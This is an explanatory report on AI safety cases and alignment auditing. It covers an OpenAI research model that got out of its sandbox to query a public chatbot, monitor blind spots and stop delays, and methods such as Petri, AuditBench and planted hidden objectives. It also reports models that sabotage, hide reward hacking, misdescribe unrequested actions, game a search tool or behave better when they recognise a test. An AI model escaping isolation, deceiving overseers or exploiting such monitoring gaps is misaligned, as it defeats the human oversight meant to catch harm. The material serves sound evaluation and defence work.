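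A rating like this can rest on inability, safeguards or alignment, and the balance among them matters when a more capable model arrives. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe and, if it is capable, a 20% chance that it is misaligned and gets past the company's monitoring. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. If a new model has a 50% chance of being capable, the risk rises to 10%, even though its alignment and the monitoring are no worse.

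The 20% is also hard to check. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic's auditing could not yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. If a company's methods would give the same reassuring results whether the true figure were 5% or 50%, no one can use those results to determine which it is. The bench trials of the insulin pump's limiter had the same defect.

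Safety would have to rely more on monitoring once the models were more capable, and there are reasons to doubt that monitoring is ready. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, lists among its topics an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that put grading pressure on models' written reasoning. Grading can undermine a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, because the model may learn to write acceptable-looking reasoning without changing its actions.

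The "low" rating may still be right, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect however poor the monitoring. But an argument that depends on inability should be accepted only for a limited time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the period the August report covers, and a reviewer of that model could not simply reuse the old conclusion.

### OpenAI's two assumptions

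On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post for a training task. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the live internet. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the model found a way to send questions to a public chatbot.

OpenAI had a safety case for the run. According to the company's summary, which Zinner quotes, it assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The argument also needed a third claim, shown in the last row of the table. The public summary doesn't mention this claim, though the full document may.

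| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the live internet | It sent questions to an outside chatbot and got replies |
| Monitoring will detect a successful attempt | It raised an alert within 15 minutes, but had underrated some other requests that also reached the internet |
| Someone or something will then stop the run | The automatic stop failed, and a person stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert |

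The monitor sometimes treated requests that had reached the internet but returned nothing useful as if they had not got through. A test that checked only whether the monitor detected successful searches would have missed this error. OpenAI also had a detector for unusual network traffic, but its configuration excluded the environment where this run took place.

The run caused little apparent harm. Most of the chatbot's replies were unhelpful, and the model told its user that it couldn't identify the author. The incident still weakens the case for relying on alignment training, because the behaviour occurred even though the model's rewards correctly penalised it. OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than continue training that model.

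OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Taken literally, this condition is weak, because a company can add a safeguard without making the remaining risk acceptable. Under the stronger condition in OpenAI's incident report, the company would verify that it had closed the gap and have testers look for other ways out before starting a new run.

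During the pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for training safety cases, which cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Including operations improves on the two assumptions, because the longest delay on 20 September came after the alarm had gone off.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current safeguards. Its research models now run inside three barriers: a sandbox with limited permissions, a virtual machine that isolates the work from the host computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet,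 the system calls security staff and stops the job automatically.

A central control system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September, the delay was two and a half hours, but much of it seems to have come from confusion about whether to give the order, which the 35-second figure doesn't cover. The automatic stop should avoid that confusion, provided the monitor recognises what has happened.

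If the barriers fail, much of the protection now depends on detection. A reviewer would want to see tests in which a model reaches the internet and gets nothing useful back, since the monitor has misjudged that case before. OpenAI has designed the control system to stop frontier models' output if the control system itself becomes unavailable. This safeguard works whatever caused the control system to become unavailable, but it would not help if the monitor mistook a breach for a failed attempt.

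### The case for layers and stages

OpenAI's strongest answer to the charge of relying on a single fix is its combination of the four layers described by 日本時事新聞: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. If one layer fails, OpenAI intends another to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene. The September incident gives this approach some support, because monitoring caught a breach that isolation had failed to prevent.

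The layers are most useful against unlisted failures when they work for different reasons. A barrier around the network can stop a confused model as well as a deceptive one. Monitoring is more vulnerable to faults in the model, because it depends partly on what the model writes about its own plans. OpenAI acknowledges this and, during training and before release, tests how easy its models are to monitor. As in the four accidents, one fault could weaken several layers at once.

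OpenAI also changes which layers it relies on as a model moves from research to internal use and then public release, and it requires a safety review before each move.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Layers that carry most of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
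| Public release | A much wider range of users and tasks | Alignment, automatic classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI says that at the research stage it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. This is sensible, and it means the safety argument doesn't fail just because an alignment fix turns out to be narrow. The next stage is harder, when staff begin to use the model in their work. The model then leaves the isolated environment and gains access to the company's systems, while the argument has to rely more on alignment.

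The position is more consistent than it may sound, because a model in research may not have finished its safety training, and OpenAI tests its alignment before releasing it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of past coding work to see how the new model behaves. These records probably include situations that nobody would think to write into a test, but they cover only the jobs that staff have already given to earlier models.

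Staged release also lets a company find problems while fewer people are exposed to them. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews alerts from the period when only its staff used the model. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, reached all its users in two days, after a small trial that measured the wrong thing. A slower release helps only if somebody also looks for failures they don't expect.

Whether alignment can be relied on in the later stages depends largely on how well the training generalises. Kutasov and colleagues have the best evidence that it can generalise. They found that teaching a model to give good advice improved its behaviour in quite different situations. But their training on near-copies of the tests did not generalise to the audits, and they have no systematic evidence of how well their better methods will work on more capable models.

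Only some methods carry over to situations unlike their training, and so far a developer can't reliably tell which ones will from the training data or the score on the original test. Someone defending a new fix therefore can't rely on the result from *Teaching Claude Why*. They would have to test that fix in situations unlike its training, preferably including some that its developers didn't choose.

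## Building alignment evaluations that find failures nobody listed

To learn whether a fix works beyond its own test, developers have to search for failures they did not have in mind. The six steps below organize that search. Researchers have tried most of the methods separately, with mixed results, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal.

All six steps use the same invented example. A company sells a writing assistant built on a language model, and users complain that it praises bad essays. The developers train the model on conversations in which an assistant gives honest criticism. In their test, 200 simulated users share weak essays, and the rate of unearned praise falls from 40% to 2%. The developers want to say that they have fixed flattery.

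### Step (a): derive scenarios from losses

The developers should start with what a user could lose, because a test set built from the complaints would contain only essays. One user might quit her job to start a business that the model should have warned her about, and another might stop taking a medicine because the model praised his reasoning. In both cases, the hazard is that the user is about to act on a false belief that the model has supported.

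They then draw the control structure, as in STPA. They treat the model's judgement of a user's work or plan as a control action, because people act on it. Each of the four ways a control action can be unsafe suggests a scenario.

| How the judgement goes wrong | Scenario to test |
|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong one | A user shares a loan application that overstates her income, and the model calls it strong |
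| The model withholds one that the user needs | A pharmacist asks the model to confirm a correct dose, and it hedges until she doubts herself |
| The model gives it too late | The model praises a plan to move abroad and mentions the visa problem after the user has resigned |
| The model abandons it too soon | The model objects to an investment, then gives way when the user says again that he is sure |

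The pharmacist's conversation would pass a test for flattery. The control structure adds further scenarios, such as a business that deploys the model instructing it to be encouraging, or another AI agent sending the model its own work to review.

Developers also have to choose how much detail to write into each test. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, a write-up from the MATS research programme, describes a pipeline that starts from a threat pathway, meaning one route by which a model's actions could contribute to a catastrophe. Several models brainstorm settings for it, another writes a one- or two-page story, and the pipeline turns the story into a "blueprint" with files, tools and a plan for the tester. The researchers compared blueprints with short prompts in 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Blueprints made repeated audits similar enough to compare, whereas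 with short prompts the auditing agent invented new surroundings each time, so five repeats were more like five different audits on one topic. Short prompts may still turn up more surprises, so it makes sense to write blueprints for the most serious losses and use short prompts for the rest.

Before using a scenario, the developers should run it on a model that is likely to fail. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) suggests trying drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. For the writing assistant's developers, the version from before the fix is an even better choice. If the old version also passes a scenario, the new one passing it is no evidence that the fix helped.

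Past incidents are still useful for checking the finished list. If the scenarios miss a failure that users have already reported, the control structure probably has a gap.

### Step (b): test variants, settings and side effects

The developers start with test cases close to the original failure and change one thing at a time. For example, they replace the essay with a poem, have the user say that her daughter wrote it, or put the conversation in Spanish. They run each version several times because a model can respond differently to the same request.

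Testing a model once on each question can hide a lot of inconsistency, even on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the lowest scored 80.5%. All five scored 100% when one success in four was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not consistently.

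These questions test ordinary competence, and Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the percentages don't carry over to alignment. The same arithmetic still applies to repeated conversations. A model with an independent 97% chance of behaving well in each conversation will behave well in four in a row 89% of the time, and in 20 in a row 54% of the time.

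Grouping results by family also shows what kind of problem remains. Suppose the writing assistant's developers create 50 families of four variants and run each variant four times, for 800 conversations in total. The model flatters the user in 16 of them, a pass rate of 98%. If the 16 failures fall in 16 different families, the model is slightly unreliable in many situations. If they all fall in one family, the model flatters the user in every run of that family, perhaps because the user says that the essay's author has died. The overall score is the same in both cases, so the developers need the results by family to find that causal path and investigate it.

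Writing hundreds of variants by hand is slow. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that automates much of this work. A developer describes a behaviour, and one AI agent works out what to look for. A second proposes scenarios, a third plays the user and any software tools in each conversation, and a judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target model showed the behaviour. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

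To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom's scores separated the two versions for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. But the results depend heavily on which model plays the user. For one planted behaviour, becoming steadily more peppy during a conversation, the gap between the two versions was about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six points when other models did. Developers should try at least two models in that role and publish the settings with the score. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer version, has a ready-made test for going along with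 a user's delusions, which would suit the writing assistant.

The developers next change the setting, because models that behave well in chat have misbehaved when given tools. In a long agent task, a user might ask the assistant to turn a flawed outline into a 40-page grant application. The developers check whether the assistant mentions the flaw before writing all 40 pages. In a test with several agents, one agent drafts a report and the assistant reviews it. The developers check whether the assistant approves bad work because the other agent says it tried hard. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* can run audits inside real coding-agent software, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

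Finally, the developers look for behaviour that the fix has made worse. A model that disagreed with every user would get a perfect score on a flattery test in which the users are always mistaken, so each scenario needs a counterpart in which the user is right. If the old model confirmed 98 of 100 correct answers and the new one confirms 85, the training has taught it to find fault. To find other side effects, the developers can ask how else a model could have scored well in training. For example, it might have learned to add a criticism to every reply, however good the user's work.

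### Step (c): search with auditing agents

So far, every test has started from the developers' own ideas. An auditing agent can explore further because it adapts to what the model does. The best-known auditing agent is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic transferred Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, alongside the release of version 3.0.

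Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an audit that begins when the developer supplies a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model invents a user, writes the target model's background instructions, simulates any tools and talks with the target for up to 30 turns. The auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach if one is unproductive. A judge model then scores the transcript on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, and a full run usually takes a few hours.

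For a comparison published in January 2026, Anthropic ran 181 seeds on each model with each of two auditors. Three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per model. Grok 4 stood out because it sometimes took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned. Two separate tests, one for unrequested actions and one for lying, could easily have missed that combination. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a model would misbehave in normal use, because they depend on which seeds somebody chose.

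Auditing agents tend to look for the problems their instructions suggest. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training hidden behaviours into models and having an AI investigator try to identify them. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, but in 30.9% when it could also read summaries of Petri audits. Petri's default seeds were mostly about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

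The summaries did help investigators detect one behaviour that matters for the writing assistant, which is deferring to users even when they are wrong. In 41 of 64 runs, investigators who had the summaries identified the model that did this, compared with 17 runs for those who had only chat. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, the summaries reduced successful identifications from 60 to 37.

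The writing assistant's developers could partly remedy this by splitting their runs. Half would use the scenarios from step (a) and Petri's seeds on sycophancy. The other half would give the auditor everyday situations, such as a week of running a small charity's accounts, without mentioning flattery. The developers should also change the auditor and judge models between runs, since two different models are less likely to miss the same failures than two runs of one model.

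An auditor can also create the failure it reports. In the code-sabotage audits of Gemini that ran Petri with short prompts, many of the flagged transcripts showed the auditor nudging the target towards sabotage. The auditor sometimes did this even when the researchers told it not to. Someone therefore has to read each flagged transcript before the developers count it as a finding.

### When a model recognises the test

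A more serious weakness of simulated conversations is evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, its developers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use.

Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of that model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored them. They found that in 43% of transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

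As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The effect could be large. If a model misbehaved in 2% of the conversations it took to be real and never in the 43% where awareness guided its choice, the audit would report a rate of 1.1%. If the model was best at recognising the scenarios where it would otherwise have been most likely to misbehave, the audit might find almost no misbehaviour. The audit could also overstate the problem, if a model misbehaves because it takes the scene for fiction and plays along.

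More realistic tests help to some extent. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and rewrote many of the seeds with concrete names and places. Among Claude models, the two changes together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. But Anthropic counted only cases where a model said it suspected a test, and had no firm evidence about unspoken awareness. Petri 3.0's realism filter is off by default.

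Making the scenarios more realistic also made the results harder to interpret. Anthropic introduced opportunities for bad behaviour later and more subtly, and some models did not detect them. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such a change may mean only that fewer models detected the opportunity. Some cues that a scenario is a test can't be removed, because testing what a model does with unusual power requires giving it that power.

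Petri's Dish add-on deals with another source of clues by running the target with the background instructions and software it would have in real use. Blueprints may help too. In the Gemini audits, the model said something looked artificial in three of the 80 conversations with short prompts and none of the 80 with blueprints, although a difference that small could be chance.

The writing assistant's developers could write each important scenario in two versions, one plainly artificial and one as realistic as possible. If the model flatters people more in the realistic version, its good score in the artificial one is weak evidence that it won't flatter real users. Similar behaviour in both is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both as tests.

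### Step (d): withhold some tests and testers

Developers who see every test result will adjust the fix until the results look good, even if they don't mean to cheat. People who did not work on the fix should therefore own some of the tests.

Researchers who build auditing tools can also be tempted to tune those tools to the tests used to evaluate them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that it used one hidden-goal exercise both to develop an agent and to test it, so the agent's score there may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on only 12 of their 56 models, leaving the other 44 as a fairer test. Kelly and colleagues publicly released only about a fifth of their questions. Petri's built-in seeds are public, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes good results on them weaker evidence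 than good results on private seeds.

The number of tests to withhold depends on how rare a failure the developers need to catch. If a model fails in one withheld scenario out of ten on average, 30 scenarios have a 96% chance of exposing at least one failure. If it fails in one out of 100, the chance is 26%.

A company can also use testers who don't know about the failures already found. For the writing assistant, it might hire a schoolteacher and a debt adviser who know nothing about the essay complaints. It would give them the old model, the new one and an unrelated one, all unlabelled, and ask them to describe anything that worries them. The debt adviser may well try something an engineer wouldn't, such as asking the assistant to improve a letter to a loan shark.

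When a model fails a withheld test, the evaluators should tell the developers which hazard occurred but not share the transcript. This slows the repair because the developers can't study the exact failure. If they need to see the transcript, the test moves to the ordinary set and someone writes a replacement.

### Step (e): plant known faults

An evaluation that finds no failure is reassuring only if it would have found one that was there. One way to test this is an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden fault and another looks for it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and keep this secret. Three of four human teams discovered the objective.

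People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could repeat it many times. A single agent solved the game in only 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, partly because agents fixated on their early hypotheses. When many agents worked separately and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A different agent, which holds hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours in another set of models, but people had to read many suspicious transcripts to get that result. Anthropic also used this agent on the Claude 4 models and found that they tended to drift into mystical talk, a behaviour few people would have thought to list in advance. Anthropic called it a "spiritual bliss" state.

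| Search | What researchers planted | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | One hidden objective | Three of four teams found it |
| One AI agent | The same objective | 13% of attempts |
| Many agents with combined findings | The same objective | 42% of attempts |
| Agent running many conversations | Ten behaviours | Seven |
| AuditBench investigator, chat only | 14 behaviours across 56 models | 35.5% of runs |
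| The same investigator with its best tool | The same behaviours | 58.0% of runs |
| Petri's reports and scores alone | Sabotage in three of five models | One of the three |
| Petri and a human auditor | The same models | All three, with no false accusations |

These results cannot be compared directly because the faults and the definitions of success differ. For instance, the AuditBench investigator gets ten guesses in each run.

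Sheshadri and colleagues also compared tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder splits that activity into features that people can often name, such as "regulation". An activation oracle is a second model that describes the activity in words. Steering adds a pattern to the activity to push the model towards a behaviour such as honesty.

Some of these tools helped with particular faults. One set of models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator identified it in one of 16 runs by chat alone, eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 without looking inside the model, using a tool that has a second model write many varied prompts for the target. The three best tools across all 56 models also worked this way. Steering the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because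 steered models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

In the game that Marks and colleagues designed, by contrast, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The best tool seems to depend on what is hidden, so using several is safer. Investigators may also fail to use a tool that surfaces good evidence. Having the target continue a piece of plain text often reveals what it learned in training, but investigators who had this option never used it in two-thirds of runs.

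Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with a short burst of narrow training, which can leave traces that are easy to read inside the model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. How often investigators find a planted fault also depends heavily on how it was planted. Across all the tools, they succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs when models had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. The average fell to 22.2% when models had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training, and no tool then beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Natural faults could be even harder to find, or easier if the model doesn't try to hide them.

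Developers can reduce this problem by planting the same fault in several ways and giving the most weight to the version that is hardest to find. They can also run the search on old models with unplanted faults that users later discovered. The writing assistant from before the fix is one such model, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would be another for anyone with access to it. These faults are realistic, but the searchers must not know about them, and the test includes only faults that somebody eventually found.

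The writing assistant's company could plant a different fault in each of three copies of the fixed model, so that one flatters everybody, another defers to users who are wrong, and the third gives only praise to people from one company. AuditBench suggests how hard each would be to find. Investigators reliably identified constant flattery through ordinary chat, but they identified deference in only about a quarter of runs. They rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers until they had a tool that made the model write the user's side of many conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and with that clue investigators succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

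If the company's search finds only the constant flatterer, the company has shown that the search can catch the fault its developers already worried about. The company should also include some clean copies to see how often the search raises a false alarm. It can later use the detection rates to help estimate how many real faults remain.

### Step (f): sort the surprises and start again

A large audit produces more transcripts than anyone can read, and averages can hide the most important ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without teaching them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign models and ran a version of Anthropic's pre-release audit, which generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Petri's overall reports and average scores pointed to only one saboteur.

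The evidence against the other two was in the individual transcripts, and the judge had nearly always flagged it, but it was lost when the system combined thousands of results. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. Scores for "bizarre" behaviour were particularly useful, perhaps because that category doesn't require anyone to specify the fault in advance. The auditor's task was easier because these saboteurs were not hiding, and Treutlein and colleagues list concealment and evaluation awareness as harder cases for future work.

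If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.03. Reviewers should therefore read the highest-scoring transcripts on every dimension, plus a random sample of the others in case the judge has missed something.

For each surprising transcript, the reader first checks whether the auditor pushed the model into the behaviour and whether the model had permission to act as it did. In one of the Gemini audits, the model looked like it was committing sabotage when it left out a test score that would have triggered a safety threshold, but the rules allowed it to exclude the score as an outlier, and it had disclosed the exclusion. The reader then reruns the scenario to see whether the behaviour recurs.

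The surviving transcripts have to be labelled, and the closest familiar label may be wrong. AuditBench's investigators read summaries that described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, labelled this sycophancy, and missed the planted behaviour as a result. The developers of the writing assistant are especially likely to make this mistake because they have spent months thinking about flattery. Having someone else label the transcripts independently would help.

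After one round, their notes might look like this.

| What happened | What it turned out to be | What goes back to step (a) |
|---|---|---|
| The model praised a dead father's poem | A variant of the known failure | More scenarios involving grief |
| It praised a bad plan after the auditor asked it to "just be supportive" | Mostly the auditor's doing | A rewritten seed |
| It would not confirm a pharmacist's correct dose | A side effect of the fix | A new hazard: a user abandons a correct belief |
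| It approved another agent's faulty report | A new failure type | Other agents as recipients of praise |
| It criticised an essay fairly, then gave it an A | A new failure type | People who rely on the grade and never read the comments |

The original test would have recorded the last transcript as a success, because it measured only what the model wrote about the essay. In the next round, the developers add teachers and admissions officers to the control structure and write scenarios in which one of them sees only the grade. They also have to reconsider other tasks where the model gives a number, such as scoring a job applicant or rating a business plan.

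A surprise may also require a change to the safety case. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it raised its alignment-risk rating because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. For the writing assistant, the developers would narrow the claim "we have fixed flattery" to comments on essays, and list the grading problem as open until they have a fix and have taken it through the same steps.

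## Estimating what remains unfound and deciding when to reopen the case

The writing assistant's model will probably still have faults that its developers have not found, however many rounds of testing they complete. The developers cannot list those faults, but they can estimate how many there are or how often the faults will cause trouble. Each of the four simple methods below depends on an assumption that tests of AI models often break, so the developers should also decide, before release, what would make them reopen the safety case.

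### Four estimates

This table uses invented numbers.

| Method | What the developers have | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 600 conversations with no flattery | Flattery in at most 3/600 = 0.5% of conversations, with 95% confidence | The tests are independent and resemble real use |
| Good–Turing | 400 failures, including 12 types seen only once | 12/400 = 3% of further failures will be of unseen types | Later failures come from the same mix as earlier ones |
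| Capture–recapture | Lists of 24 and 20 faults from two teams, with 12 in common | 24 × 20 / 12 = 40 faults in all, so 8 unfound | The teams search independently, and no fault is much harder to find than another |
| Planted faults | A search that found 7 of 10 planted faults | The search detects 70% of faults | Planted faults are as hard to find as real ones |

The rule of three comes from asking how high a model's failure rate could plausibly be if it passed every test. A model that flattered 0.5% of users would get through 600 independent conversations without a failure about 5% of the time, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so 0.5% is the 95% upper bound. But if the 600 conversations are ten variants of each of 60 scenarios, and the model tends to treat the variants alike, the developers have closer to 60 independent trials, and the upper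 bound rises to about 5%.

To see why the Good–Turing estimate works, suppose we pick one of the 400 failures at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. It would be a new type only if it were one of the 12 without a match, a chance of 12 in 400. Multiplying this share by the overall failure rate gives a rough value for *u*, the unlisted paths in the residual-risk formula. If the model fails in two conversations out of 1,000, *u* is about six in 100,000. The result depends on how people label failures. Splitting "flatters a grieving user" into poems, eulogies and letters would mean more types had appeared only once, which would raise the estimate even though the model is the same. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are.

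Ecologists estimate fish populations by capture–recapture. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next. Here, the team with 20 faults found half of the other team's 24. If it found half of all faults, there are 40 in total. The two lists contain 32 different faults, so eight would remain unfound.

Finding seven of ten planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%. If the same search also found 14 real faults, a 70% detection rate would imply about 20 real faults in total, with six unfound. The number unfound would be 26 at a 35% detection rate and one at 93%. Planting 100 faults and finding 70 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 79%, but that rate would not apply to real faults if they are harder to find than planted ones. In AuditBench, the average success rate fell from 51.3% to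 22.2% when researchers planted the same behaviours in a way that hid them better.

### Searchers who miss the same things

Two teams' lists may overlap because the teams have found nearly everything, or because both are good at finding the same faults. Suppose a model has 100 faults, 40 easy and 60 hard, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 42 faults, with 33 in common. Capture–recapture then gives a total of about 53. Since the teams have found 51 between them, they would conclude that about two remain, when the true number is 49.

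The best-known evidence that people working separately make the same mistakes is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Some engineers had proposed running several versions of a program together and having them vote, because they expected that separately written versions would rarely fail on the same input. To test this, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran every program on a million test cases.

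The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that programs would have failed together in about 126 of the tests. They failed together in 1,255, ten times as many, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Even the version by the programmer with the most real-time experience shared several faults with others. The programs were short and addressed a single problem, so the tenfold figure may not hold elsewhere.

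Something similar happens when AI models act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two responses and measured how often they were wrong about the same pairs. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

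*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, and that models from the same developer are more alike. Hossain and colleagues saw almost no difference between strong judges from the same company and those from different companies. Adding weaker judges made the group more independent, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three alone. An auditing team should still use models from several companies, but it should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. When it applies the rule of three, it should count conversations, not judges' votes.

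Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. Testing such systems directly is also impractical. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

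### When most surprises happen only once

Finding and fixing faults works well if a few kinds of fault cause most of the trouble. In a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary self-driving cars that each meet a dangerous surprise every million miles and differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are. This table adds a Good–Turing row to his example.

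| After a billion miles of testing | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds that have appeared | Almost all, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Good–Turing estimate of the share of further surprises that will be new | Close to 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind they saw | Far more than a million | 1.01 million |

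In the right-hand column, engineers would fix about 1,000 problems, each with a good report behind it, and the car would be only 1% better. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail, meaning that rare events together make up a large share of the total. Koopman put a question mark after the term when he applied it to real roads, and nobody can know in advance which column a new system belongs in. Good–Turing estimation helps a team find out because it needs only the failures already collected. If most failure types have appeared only once, fixing them one at a time will barely reduce the risk. Waymo's repeated fixes might fit either column, and the company could check by classifying its own incidents.

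*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends generalising from the situations cars have met to whole classes of unusual situations. A safeguard that works without recognising the situation also helps. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* proposes remote assistance for this purpose, provided that companies take its quality seriously. The wrong answer from a remote worker in Austin shows why he adds that condition.

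### Testing on real conversations

Developers' tests differ from what users do, and none of the four estimates corrects for this. One remedy is to take the inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes the openings of real conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Real openings also contain fewer signs of a test, which reduces evaluation awareness.

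The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results from real use. Across three releases, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 84% of the time, counting only behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Their forecasts of the GPT-5.4 rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate for most behaviours that changed substantially.

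The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, and estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. Forecasts like these therefore need realistic software around the model as well as realistic questions.

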